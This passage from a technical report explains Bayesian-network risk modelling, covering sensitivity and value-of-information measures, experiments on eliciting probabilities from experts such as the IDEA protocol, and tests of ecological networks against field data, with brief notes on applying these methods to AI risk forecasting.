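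The choice of sensitivity measure can change the ranking of inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim compared several measures on a model of how materials respond to stress, with ten uncertain inputs. One input explained about 70 percent of the variance, and the next explained about 10 percent. The delta index ranked a different input second and gave the top three much closer scores. Taking the logarithm of the output leaves delta unchanged but can greatly change the variance shares. This matters for estimates of catastrophic losses, where a few extreme draws can account for most of the variance.

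### Value of information

None of these scores takes account of what anyone will do with the answer. Value of information does. It is the expected result of deciding after an observation minus the expected result of deciding now:

Value = E[best result given the observation] − best expected result without it

Suppose a fish kill costs $1 million and stopping the runoff for a summer costs $40,000. Stopping the runoff lowers the expected loss by about $55,000, so the manager should do it. With a perfect weather forecast, the manager would know whether the reduction will be $67,500, in a hot summer, or $47,250, in a cooler one. Both exceed $40,000, so the manager would stop the runoff either way, which makes the forecast worth nothing.

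If stopping the runoff costs $60,000 instead, the manager without a forecast should let the runoff continue. With a forecast, the manager would stop it only in hot summers, which occur in 40 percent of years, and gain $7,500 each time, so the forecast is worth $3,000 a summer. The mutual information between heat and fish kills is 0.021 bits in both cases.

Oxygen has by far the highest mutual information, but measuring it may not help with this decision at all, because by the time oxygen is low, the fertiliser is already in the water. The measurement could still help with a different decision, such as whether to pump air into the bay.

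Lehikoinen (2014), in *Bayesian Network applications for environmental risk assessment*, lists as a strength of the method that a network can show where the uncertainty lies and whether it matters for a decision. *Price vs. Value of Marine Monitoring* (2016) applies value of information to marine monitoring, which people often consider expensive. Kaikkonen and colleagues point out that the calculation requires economic values for the outcomes. People are much less likely to agree on the price of a catastrophe than on that of a fish kill, where rough agreement is possible. Without an exact price, a modeller can still ask the weaker question of whether any plausible result of a measurement could change what we would do.

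### Where the measures mislead

Mutual information depends on how often a cause varies as well as on how strong its effect is. Suppose heavy runoff occurs in 99 percent of summers, with everything else in the network unchanged. Its mutual information with fish kills falls from 0.034 to about 0.001 bits, because a manager learns almost nothing new by observing it. Stopping it would still cut the probability of a kill from 0.30 to 0.12. A manager who dropped runoff from the programme because of its low score would give up the most effective remedy in the model.

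Very rare causes have the same problem. A chemical spill that happens one summer in a thousand and always kills the fish would score only about 0.0025 bits. For risks like these, the modeller should set the cause to "present" and then to "absent" and compare the outputs.

A near-zero score can also indicate a mistake. With the higher boundary in Kuhnert and Hayes's lobster network, the catch could have almost no mutual information with the decision to intervene, however much fishing affects lobsters. A fisheries expert seeing that score should suspect the boundary before concluding that the catch is unimportant.

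High scores also need careful interpretation, because no node in a chain can have more mutual information with the outcome than the node after it. Runoff affects fish only through oxygen, so oxygen would score at least as high as runoff whatever numbers the experts supplied. If the modeller added a node for fish gasping at the surface between low oxygen and death, that node would score at least as high as oxygen, even though the change added no information about the bay. It is more useful to compare causes at a similar distance from the outcome, or only those that a manager can observe in time to act.

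The most serious limit is that every score depends on the network having the right variables and arrows. Suppose that hot weather also brings the toxic alga from the earlier example. The mutual information then rises from 0.021 to 0.048 bits for heat and falls from 0.034 to 0.021 bits for runoff. A team using the original network would rank runoff above heat, which is the wrong order. The large slope for fish kills with adequate oxygen suggests that something is missing, because the probability of such kills has to cover every cause of death the model leaves out, but the team couldn't learn from it that one of those causes is an alga.

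## Experiments on eliciting probabilities from experts

The most important number in the fish-kill network is how often fish die when there is enough oxygen. Without records, an expert would have to estimate it. From about 2010, the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested ways of getting such estimates from experts. They asked experts questions whose answers the researchers already knew or would soon learn, and scored the replies.

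### Asking for a range

An expert who gives 80 percent intervals should capture the true value eight times in ten. Most people capture it less often, which makes them overconfident. The usual three-point question fixes the confidence level in advance and asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a four-step question that lets experts choose their own level:

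1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How sure are you, between 50 and 100 percent, that the truth lies between your two limits?

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies. In two, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80 percent intervals contained the truth 68.1 percent of the time. The four-step question did better than the three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or negligible. The researchers also report much less overconfidence than earlier studies found, but those studies asked different people different questions.

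*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that has people make a series of choices and works out the range of values consistent with those choices, instead of asking them to state a range. In four experiments, the tool produced much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses than eight formats in which people stated values directly.

### Whether respected experts are more accurate

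For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as biosecurity, public health and weed ecology, ranging from novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the other participants would answer factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

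The experts agreed closely on who would do well. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85, and the agreement held even in workshops where most people had only just met. But the peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, where a negative correlation means that experts with higher ratings tended to be more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

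Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, though, so a correlation of −0.4 would usually not be statistically significant. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18. Status may therefore predict accuracy slightly, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy.

In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most respected member's answers, or more accurate. Burgman and colleagues used that member's answers from before the discussion, which favours the group. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on one eminent person, as the first polar bear network did. Burgman, Carr and colleagues (2011) warn in *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment* that an expert's social standing can produce judgements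 that are "both unassailable and wrong".

### One question through the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) uses the four-step question. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) illustrates the protocol with a question about crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Experts had to predict the density of starfish that a 2016 survey would find on Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, measured as the average number that an observer towed behind a boat would count in two minutes.

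In the **Investigate** step, each expert researches the question and answers it privately. They may consult anyone outside the group. The guide recommends 10 to 20 people of varied age, background and specialism, who mainly need to understand the question. It advises holding back past data until the discussion, because people tend to anchor on any figure they see.

The analyst then rescales the intervals to a common confidence level, usually 80 or 90 percent:

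new lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / stated confidence

new upper limit = best + (highest − best) × 80 / stated confidence

Here are three invented answers to the starfish question:

| Expert | Lowest | Best | Highest | Stated confidence | Interval rescaled to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60 percent | 0 to 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 80 percent | 0.05 to 0.30 |
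| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 90 percent | 0.12 to 1.10 |
| Average | | 0.20 | | | 0.06 to 0.67 |

For expert A, the formula gives a lower limit of −0.04. A reef can't have a negative number of starfish, so the analyst raises the limit to 0. The rescaling is also approximate. It widens A's interval by a factor of 1.33, whereas a bell-shaped distribution would need a factor of 1.52 to go from 60 to 80 percent confidence. Hemming and colleagues say that the choice of method makes little difference to the graphs that experts discuss. It could matter more if a modeller used the rescaled limits directly in a risk model.

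In the **Discuss** step, the experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the value very high or very low and clears up any differences in how people read the question. The group doesn't try to reach agreement. In one group in the real starfish exercise, all but one member gave a best estimate of 0.50 or less, but the other member's was so high that the group's mean was 10.16.

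In the estimate step, everyone answers again in private, so nobody has to defend a number in front of a senior colleague. Three members of the starfish group changed their answers.

**Aggregate.** The analyst averages the second-round best estimates, lower limits and upper limits, leaving out anyone who dropped out after the first round. The starfish group's mean fell to 0.32, compared with the 0.14 that the survey later found.

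This was a big improvement, but taking the median of the first answers would have given 0.50 or less without any discussion. The final mean was also still on the opposite side of 0.22 from the true value, and the Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 as the start of an outbreak.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the protocol omits the fourth step, and experts give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. Nobody can check those limits directly. If experts put the probability of a war at 5 to 20 percent and no war occurs, we still don't know whether the true probability was in that range.

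The guide advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, an 81-row probability table would take more than four days.

### Tests on a reef and in a forecasting tournament

The starfish question came from a larger test, which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature, river discharge and the catch of coral trout. Monitoring later provided answers for 13 of them. The exercise ran by email in two rounds over five weeks, and 58 people completed both.

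The typical group's 80 percent intervals contained 69 percent of the true values before discussion and 77 percent afterwards, a gain of one question in 13. After discussion, six of the eight groups had more accurate best estimates than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. These revisions improved the group averages less, since only about half the changes in the averages made them more accurate.

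Pooling all 58 people gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine. This is what we would expect if experts share some of their errors. Suppose that their errors are equally large on average and that any two experts' errors have correlation r. Then:

variance of the average of n experts = variance of one expert × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If the correlation between experts' errors (r) is 0.3, averaging eight experts' estimates reduces the typical error to 62 percent of one expert's. Averaging 58 reduces it only to 56 percent, because averaging can't remove the error that all the experts share.

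The reef study's accuracy score has a weakness that matters for risk models. It rescales each question so that the lowest answer anyone gave is 0 and the highest is 1, and then computes:

error = |log₁₀((truth + 1) / (answer + 1))|

Hemming and colleagues wanted answers ten times too high and ten times too low to be penalized equally. But adding 1 prevents this when one answer is far above the others. If the starfish answers ranged from 0 to 60, an answer ten times the true density would have an error of 0.009, and an answer one-tenth of it would have an error of 0.0009. Both are small compared with the maximum error of about 0.3. A good score on such a question therefore doesn't show that someone can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

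Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tested the protocol on probabilities instead. Their data come from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

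Brier score = 2 × (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5.

Most participants' scores improved after discussion. Those who posted more comments and sources also had better scores, though this may be because diligent people both post more and estimate better. Participants who gave narrower intervals were not reliably more accurate, so confidence alone is not a reason to give an expert's estimates more weight.

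Neither the reef study nor the tournament had a control group that answered twice without discussion. Both papers acknowledge that the second answers might have improved simply because people thought about the questions again.

### Experts outside their own field

AI forecasters have to judge events that no one has experienced directly. The reef study is a partial comparison, because 21 of its 76 participants had never given expert advice about the reef, and some worked as far away as Italy and Mexico. Hemming and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between participants who had given such advice and those who hadn't, or between Australians and others. Participants also rated their own knowledge of five topics, and these ratings were almost uncorrelated with accuracy. For two of the topics, however, the accuracy measure used a single question.

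Specialists can make slightly less accurate forecasts in their own area. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether repeating laboratory studies would give the same results. When a study was in their speciality, 63 percent of their forecasts put the chance of success at 75 percent or more, compared with 51 percent for other studies. Their average error score, where higher is worse, was 0.61 for studies in their speciality and 0.52 for the rest. The confidence interval for the difference in error scores just included zero, so the evidence that specialists were more optimistic about work in their own area is stronger than the evidence that they were less accurate.

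Both studies support including people from neighbouring fields. But the reef participants could look up past measurements, and some of their comments suggested that they had simply extended the trend. Hemming and colleagues warn that this raises doubts about expert judgement when conditions depart sharply from the past. Participants also estimated how many reefs in a southern area would show coral bleaching in 2016. They raised their estimates as news of severe bleaching spread during the exercise. Much of that news was about the warmer north, and they had little way of knowing how far it applied to the south.

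### Equal weights and earned weights

Equal weighting is simple, but it gives the worst forecaster in the group as much influence as the best. The Classical Model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, makes experts earn their weights on test questions. For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, 5 percent of the true values should fall below an expert's lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 percent above the highest. The model scores how well the results match this pattern, and multiplies that by a score for how concentrated the expert's distributions are:

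weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information

An expert therefore gains little by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the truth.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied this model to the reef data in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They also compared two ways of giving experts equal weight: averaging the limits of their intervals and pooling their distributions. Suppose one expert's 90 percent interval for a quantity is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90. Averaging the limits, as the IDEA protocol usually does, gives 45 to 55, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Pooling the distributions gives an interval from just above 10 to just below 90, which preserves the disagreement.

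On the reef questions, 90 percent intervals made by averaging limits contained the true answer 77 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the pooled distributions. With equal weights, the pooled intervals were much wider. Earned weights narrowed them by about a tenth of the full range of answers, without a clear loss of calibration. For this group, choosing between averaging and pooling affected calibration more than choosing the weights did.

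Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which favours earned weights. They cite a collection of 78 studies, mostly outside ecology, in which earned weights beat equal weights 76 times when tested this way. Hanea and colleagues cite a stricter analysis that held back some questions for testing, and earned weights still won in 54 of 73 studies. In the tournament itself, a group of the previous year's best forecasters did better than the other groups, though the difference was not statistically significant.

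Weighting experts by their performance on test questions requires questions that resemble the real ones. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored. They also note that nobody knows how different test questions can be from the real ones before the weights lose their value. For AI catastrophe, analysts could test experts on next year's benchmark scores or reported cyberattacks, but skill at those forecasts might not carry over to a question about losing control of an AI system.

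### How vague wording creates false disagreement

The agencies that collect the reef data checked the questions before the study began. Two questions, about coral bleaching and the number of days with water above 28 degrees, still turned out to be ambiguous, and the answers varied widely. Suppose one expert counts a day if the water passes 28 degrees at any time, while another counts it only if the daily average does. They might answer 60 and 20 days even if they agree completely about the sea temperature. Averaging their answers would give 40, which is wrong under either reading.

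Vague wording can also hide a real disagreement when two experts give the same number for different reasons. A facilitator is less likely to notice this because the guide suggests starting the discussion from contrasting answers.

Experts can also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the fish-kill network, the probability of a fish kill given heavy runoff is 0.30, but the probability of heavy runoff given a fish kill is 0.52. An expert who was asked for the first but gave the second would enter a number that is much too high. In a talk on *Risk and expert judgment*, Burgman (2026) still advises facilitators to expect problems with conditional probabilities and base rates, and to encourage groups to discuss and revise what a question means. Groups would need to do the same for a question about whether AI "helps" an attacker, since some experts might count any use of a chatbot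 and others might count only help that the attacker could not have found elsewhere.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of the 14 reef questions asked for a probability under a stated combination of conditions, which every row of a conditional probability table requires. Someone who predicts water temperature well may still be bad at imagining a hot summer with heavy runoff and no wind. The researchers also wrote the questions, so the experiments don't show whether a group of experts would choose the right variables and the right arrows between them.

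All the participants in these experiments were people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adopts the IDEA protocol for AI risk and explores using language models as additional estimators. Averaging helps only to the extent that the estimators make different errors, and repeated answers from one model may well share most of their errors. If the correlation between errors were 0.9, averaging ten answers would reduce the typical error by only 5 percent.

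Probabilities of rare events are the hardest to test. Suppose experts give each of 155 independent events, as many as there were questions in the tournament, a probability of 0.1 percent. If the experts are right, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the events happens. If the true probability of each event is 1 percent, ten times higher, that chance is still 21 percent. The Brier score would hardly separate the two cases either. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent when the truth is 1 percent does worse than one who says 1 percent by an average of only 0.00016 points per question, on a scale from 0 to 2.

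## Tests of ecological networks against field data

A network can predict badly even if experts answered each question well, because its arrows may be wrong or the errors in its tables may add up. Validation, which means checking a model's predictions against observations that nobody used to build it, can reveal this. Ecologists have validated some of their networks, and how good the results look depends heavily on the score they chose.

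### Scoring predictions

Suppose we have records of 100 summers in bays like the one in the fish-kill example, and fish died in 17 of them. The kills occurred in 14 of the 27 summers with low oxygen and 3 of the 73 with adequate oxygen. If we enter the measured oxygen into the network, it forecasts a 50 percent chance of a kill when oxygen is low and a 5 percent chance when it is adequate. We can compare the network with two models that ignore oxygen, one that always forecasts a 1 percent chance of a kill and one that always forecasts 17 percent.

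The **error rate** is the share of cases in which the predicted state was wrong. If a forecast of 50 percent or more counts as predicting a kill, the network raises 13 false alarms and misses 3 kills, for an error rate of 16 percent. The two models that never predict a kill are wrong 17 percent of the time, so judged by error rate alone, measuring the oxygen improves the predictions very little.

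**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The network agrees with the records in 84 percent of summers. If its 27 warnings had fallen on random summers, it would have agreed in 65 percent (0.27 × 0.17 + 0.73 × 0.83). Its kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.54, compared with 0 for a model that never warns.

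The **area under the ROC curve** is the probability that a randomly chosen summer with a kill had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen summer without one, counting ties as half. The curve plots the share of summers with a kill that got a warning against the share of summers without a kill that got one, as the warning threshold moves. The area therefore doesn't depend on where we set the threshold.

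Two other scores use the probabilities directly. **Logarithmic loss** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It punishes confident mistakes: an event that happens after a forecast of 50 percent adds 0.7 to the total, and one that happens after a forecast of 1 percent adds 4.6. **Spherical payoff** is the average of

p / √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities given to all the states. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

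| Measure | Network with oxygen measured | Always 1 percent | Always 17 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 16 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic loss (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Spherical payoff | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A model that ignores all the evidence and badly underestimates the risk still gets a seemingly respectable spherical payoff of 0.83 here. The network is well calibrated, since fish died in 52 percent of the summers to which it gave a 50 percent risk and in 4 percent of those to which it gave 5 percent. But the model that gives every summer a 17 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish dangerous summers from safe ones. Any of these scores is hard to interpret without the score of a model that always gives the same answer.

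### A network trained on river data

One of the most thorough tests comes from Death, Death and colleagues (2015), in *How good are Bayesian belief networks for environmental management?* They used invertebrate samples that Massey University researchers had collected between 1994 and 2007 at 963 river sites in the south of New Zealand's North Island. An index based on how many pollution-sensitive animals live at a site rated 496 sites clean, 262 moderate and 205 poor. A model that classed every site as clean would be wrong at 48.5 percent of them.

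Death and colleagues began with 85 mapped variables and cut them to nine predictors. Four described water chemistry (nitrogen, phosphorus, calcium and hardness), three described the habitat along the reach (shade, native vegetation on the banks and type of flow), and the other two were upstream slope and the share of the catchment in pasture. Two intermediate nodes, for water chemistry and habitat quality, kept the final probability table small. The team used an algorithm to learn the probability tables from 662 randomly chosen sites and kept the other 300 for the test. They used the same nine predictors in four other methods.

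| Method | Error rate | Cohen's kappa | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 28.0 percent | 0.53 | not given |
| Logistic regression | 32.7 percent | 0.44 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 35.3 percent | 0.42 | 0.788 |
| Neural network | 38.0 percent | 0.39 | 0.768 |
| Classification tree | 38.0 percent | 0.39 | 0.729 |

The Bayesian network clearly outperformed a model that gives each class its overall frequency at every site, with a logarithmic loss of 0.72 compared with about 1.03. Its lead over the other methods is less certain, because Death and colleagues repeated the random split of the data ten times and kept the network that performed best, and they describe no such selection for the other methods. With 300 test sites, chance alone shifts an error rate by two or three percentage points, so the best of ten splits would typically look three or four points better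 than the average one. That difference is most of the network's lead over logistic regression. Death and colleagues also seem to have chosen the boundaries between states before splitting the data, in which case the test sites influenced the network.

Death and colleagues conclude that the network did moderately better than the other methods, though they also describe its predictive ability as similar to theirs. Because they kept the best of ten splits, the more modest description seems safer. The network's clearer advantage is that managers can see the links and change a node to see the effects. But its tables came from data on hundreds of measured sites, so its good result isn't evidence that networks with tables from experts predict well.

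Death and colleagues also compare their spherical payoff of 0.76 with scores of 0.70 to 0.96 for an earlier network that predicted the ages of martens. Such comparisons are weak because a forecast that gives every state the same probability scores 0.71 with two states and 0.58 with three, and a model can score much higher just by giving a high probability to one very common state.

### Networks that rely on experts

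The Goulburn River network for native fish combined experts' judgements with survey data. Pollino and colleagues noted in 2007 that there was little formal guidance on how to do this. The modellers treated each expert opinion as if it were a sample of cases. Suppose experts put the probability of low fish numbers under certain conditions at 0.3, and the modellers count this opinion as 10 cases, 3 of them with low numbers. If surveys add 20 real cases, 12 of them with low numbers, the combined probability is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 0.5.

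The result depends on how many cases the experts' opinion counts as, which the modellers chose by trial and error. If the data changed a table more than seemed realistic, they gave the experts more weight and tried again. In the last trial, the experts' table for water quality counted as 24 cases and their table for structural habitat as only one. This is a reasonable way to stop a few odd surveys from distorting a table, but it also lets the experts' opinion outweigh evidence that it is wrong.

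The survey data came from 23 sites and made up 949 cases, a fifth of which the modellers held back for testing. The network's error rate was 5.8 percent for the future abundance of native fish and zero for their future diversity. These rates are much lower than those for New Zealand's rivers, but they are weaker evidence. The modellers attributed them to a lack of variation in the data. If nearly every case has the same outcome, a model that always predicts that outcome will almost never be wrong. The modellers also compared the network's predictions with fish surveys along the main river, and the trends broadly matched. They could compare only trends because the network gives probabilities and the surveys give relative abundance.

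Wildlife biologists have tested networks that rely even more on experts. The king rail is a secretive waterbird with too few sightings for most statistical models. Drew and Collazo (2012), in *Expert knowledge as a foundation for the management of secretive species*, described a pilot network of its habitat, built from expert knowledge to help the US Fish and Wildlife Service plan conservation. In 2025, *Predicting secretive species distribution using Bayesian networks with and without expert elicitation* tested two ways of building king rail networks in the Mississippi Alluvial Valley. One used several experts who reviewed one another's contributions double-blind, while the other used a single expert who relied on a literature review. The study then compared how well the networks predicted where birdwatchers and satellite tags had recorded king rails.

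The single expert's networks performed as well as the peer-reviewed ones or better, and their predictions were more consistent across the region. Preliminary data suggest that the peer-reviewed networks may be better at distinguishing king rail sites from other species' sites within smaller areas. The comparison shows that even an elaborate review of the experts' answers can't replace a field test, since reviewers who share a mistaken idea about a bird will approve it. We can't conclude that one expert is generally enough, because with only one we can't tell whether that person was unusually good.

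A study of feral pigs in northern Australia, *Modelling seasonal habitat suitability for wide-ranging species*, built a separate version of its model for each expert and tested each one against independent records of pigs. It used the Boyce index, which is near 1 when animals are found mostly in habitat the model rates highly and near 0 when the ratings are no better than chance. Three experts assumed that pigs would travel up to 3 kilometres between food, water and shelter. Their versions had average scores of 0.58 to 0.85 in the wet season and 0.69 to 0.86 in the dry season. Another expert assumed 1 kilometre, and that version scored 0.33 in the wet season and 0.44 in the dry season.

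The expert-built models generally performed well. Differences between the experts hardly affected the Bayesian network at the core of the model. Most of the uncertainty came from how far each expert thought pigs would walk, which entered the calculation separately. A team that carefully elicited every probability table but chose a single travel distance without consulting anyone could have missed the assumption that mattered most.

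Simple expert judgements about habitat can also be right for some species and wrong for others. In *Use of occupancy models to evaluate expert knowledge-based species-habitat relationships*, Iglecia and Collazo compared experts' rankings of vegetation types with bird surveys. The rankings helped predict the presence of eastern wood-pewees and brown-headed nuthatches, but not of red-headed woodpeckers, which use a wider range of habitat. The study did not use a Bayesian network, but modellers often fill such networks' probability tables with rankings like these.

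### Moving a network to a new place

A random split tests a network on sites that resemble its training sites, but managers often want to use the network elsewhere. Before building their final network, Death and colleagues trained one on only the 194 sites in the Manawatu catchment. It misclassified 17.5 percent of these sites, with a kappa of 0.70. It misclassified 46.8 percent of the 769 sites in other catchments, with a kappa of 0.21. Classifying all 769 as clean would have given an error rate of 49.2 percent.

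The transferred network's probabilities were even worse than its error rate suggests. Its spherical payoff was 0.57 and its logarithmic loss was 3.09, whereas a forecast that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third scores 0.58 and 1.10. A manager would have been better off using that forecast. The high logarithmic loss means the network often gave very low probabilities to the observed class, probably because some combinations of conditions were rare or absent among its 194 training sites.

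The transfer worked better in the other direction. A network trained on the 769 sites, which came from about 40 catchments, misclassified 36.1 percent of the Manawatu sites. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more sites and how much from having more kinds of river.

Networks for phosphorus pollution have had similar problems. *A systems approach to modelling phosphorus pollution risk in Scottish rivers* (Glendell et al., 2022) describes a network built from expert knowledge, published results and local data and applied to seven catchments. Averaged over the seven catchments, the network gave a 78 percent probability that phosphorus would be low enough for good ecological status, compared with 81 percent from measurements. But the average hides errors in both directions. The network overestimated this probability by more than 10 percent in two catchments, underestimated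 it by more than 10 percent in three, and was within 10 percent in the other two.

A mapped version of the network had a percentage bias ranging from −1.7 to 292 percent across catchments. Percentage bias is the difference between predicted and measured concentrations as a share of the measured ones, so at 292 percent the prediction is almost four times the measured concentration. Glendell and colleagues call this satisfactory, although elsewhere they treat 50 percent as the limit of acceptable bias. They point out that infrequent river sampling can itself be wrong by more than 200 percent at low concentrations. This is a fair defence of the network, but it also means that the data can't show that the network is right. The test was also not fully independent, because the team had adjusted the mapped version to fit the measured concentrations.

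Irish monitoring stations recorded phosphorus many times a day for seven years, which removed much of the doubt about measurement. In *Transferability of a Bayesian Belief Network across diverse agricultural catchments*, Negri, Schurch and colleagues (2024) applied a network developed for Ballycanew, where rain runs off heavy clay soils, to three other farming catchments. They could cite only one earlier water-quality network tested in several catchments, the Scottish one.

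| Catchment | Bias, original network | Bias, repaired network | Measured chance of exceeding the phosphorus standard | Original network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballycanew (where the network came from) | 80 percent | 49 percent | 88 percent | 65 percent | 61 percent |
| Dunleer | 94 percent | 45 percent | 99 percent | 58 percent | 55 percent |
| Timoleague | 285 percent | −5 percent | 80 percent | 72 percent | 88 percent |
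| Castledockrell | 445 percent | 18 percent | 28 percent | 46 percent | 18 percent |

The original network failed badly in Timoleague and Castledockrell because most of their stream water comes from underground, and the network had no node for phosphorus in groundwater. Better estimates for the existing tables could not have fixed this. Negri and colleagues added a groundwater node, using measurements from wells near the streams, and this accounted for most of the improvement. They also asked three experts how much phosphorus the streams absorb in each season, and added a sewage works in Castledockrell to the network. After these changes, the bias fell in all four catchments.

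The repairs did not improve the estimated chance of exceeding the legal standard in the same way. In Dunleer, the river exceeds the standard 99 percent of the time, but the original network predicted 58 percent and the repaired one 55 percent. The repairs also made the estimate for Ballycanew less accurate and moved the one for Timoleague from 8 points too low to 8 points too high. Only the estimate for Castledockrell improved. The network's predictions are spread much more widely than real concentrations, so even when they are centred correctly, too many of them fall below the standard. This is the more serious error for a risk model, because people usually use one to find the probability of crossing a threshold.

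Negri and colleagues therefore recommend using the network to estimate typical concentrations and ranges rather than the probability of breaking the standard. Even the reduction in bias needs an independent test, because they tested the corrections on the same catchments where they had found the faults.

*Guidelines for model adaptation* describes an easier transfer, in which researchers applied a general seagrass network to two species in Arcachon Bay, France. They kept all the arrows and asked experts for new probability tables where growth and seasonal reproduction differed. This is sensible if the same processes operate in both places. In the Irish case, measurements showed that the processes differed, and without those measurements the team would have had little reason to doubt the original arrows.

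### How often modellers test their networks

Most published networks have been tested much less than these. *Bayesian belief networks in environmental modelling* (Newton, 2009) reports a review of 50 publications that found a widespread lack of rigorous testing and described many of the models as preliminary. Aguilera and colleagues reviewed networks in environmental modelling two years later. According to Death and colleagues, that review found that a third of the studies had built the network from expert opinion alone, and over half had no independent check of its accuracy. Death and colleagues remark that nobody would present a regression equation to managers without showing how well it fits.

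McDonald, Ryder and Tighe (2015), in *Developing best-practice Bayesian Belief Networks in Ecological Risk Assessments*, reviewed work from 2002 to 2014 on rivers and estuaries and likewise looked for where practice needed to improve. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 44 networks for ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. Of these, 13 relied on experts rather than data, 23 used both, and 8 used data alone.

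In 2020, Kaikkonen and colleagues found much the same in environmental risk assessment. They screened 497 papers and analysed 72. Many of the 72 still reported no validation, including a large number that had used experts or stakeholders to build the model. The most common validation method was comparison with an existing model, followed by sensitivity analysis and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. Of these, only cross-validation necessarily involves observations. Two models can agree because they share a mistake, and sensitivity analysis can show what a prediction depends on without testing whether it is true. Most of the studies that used sensitivity analysis did so to find the main causes of a risk rather than to check the model. More than 30 percent of the papers also gave no information about how they had divided quantities into states.

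These surveys covered different kinds of network and used different definitions of validation, so we can't calculate a trend from them. But the complaint barely changed between 2009 and 2020, even though guidelines became much more detailed. *Good practice in Bayesian network modelling*, for example, recommends a set of quantitative and qualitative evaluations. *Habitat suitability modelling of rare species using Bayesian networks* (Hamilton, Pollino and Jakeman, 2015) showed that modellers can evaluate a model in several ways even when they have too little data for a standard test.

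Since 2020, the best tests have become more demanding, as the Irish and king rail studies show, but ordinary practice may not have changed as much. An April 2026 study of Henan Province, China, *Identifying driving mechanisms and threshold effects of trade-offs and synergies*, held back 30 percent of its data for testing and found its network was about 76 percent accurate. This was more testing than many earlier studies did. But the study took the figure as a sign of "high reliability", and 76 percent could be excellent or useless depending on how common the most frequent state is. A random split of data from one province also can't show whether the network would work in another.

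### Whether a network can help without predicting well

Many modellers would say that these tests don't measure whether a decision tool serves its purpose. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* defines validation as measuring how well a system meets the operational need it was designed for. Glendell and colleagues similarly call the Scottish network "fit for purpose" as a decision-support tool, despite its errors in individual catchments.

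The argument is sound up to a point, because a decision depends on the difference in risk between two options, and a network can estimate that difference correctly even when its estimate for each option is wrong. In the fish-kill example, stopping the runoff lowered the probability of a kill by 5.5 percentage points, which justified spending $40,000 because a kill would cost $1 million. Suppose the true probability of a kill is 10 points higher than the network's estimate at every oxygen level, perhaps because of a disease. The overall risk is then 27.3 percent rather than 17.3, which is a large error, but stopping the runoff still lowers the risk by 5.5 points, so the spending is still justified.

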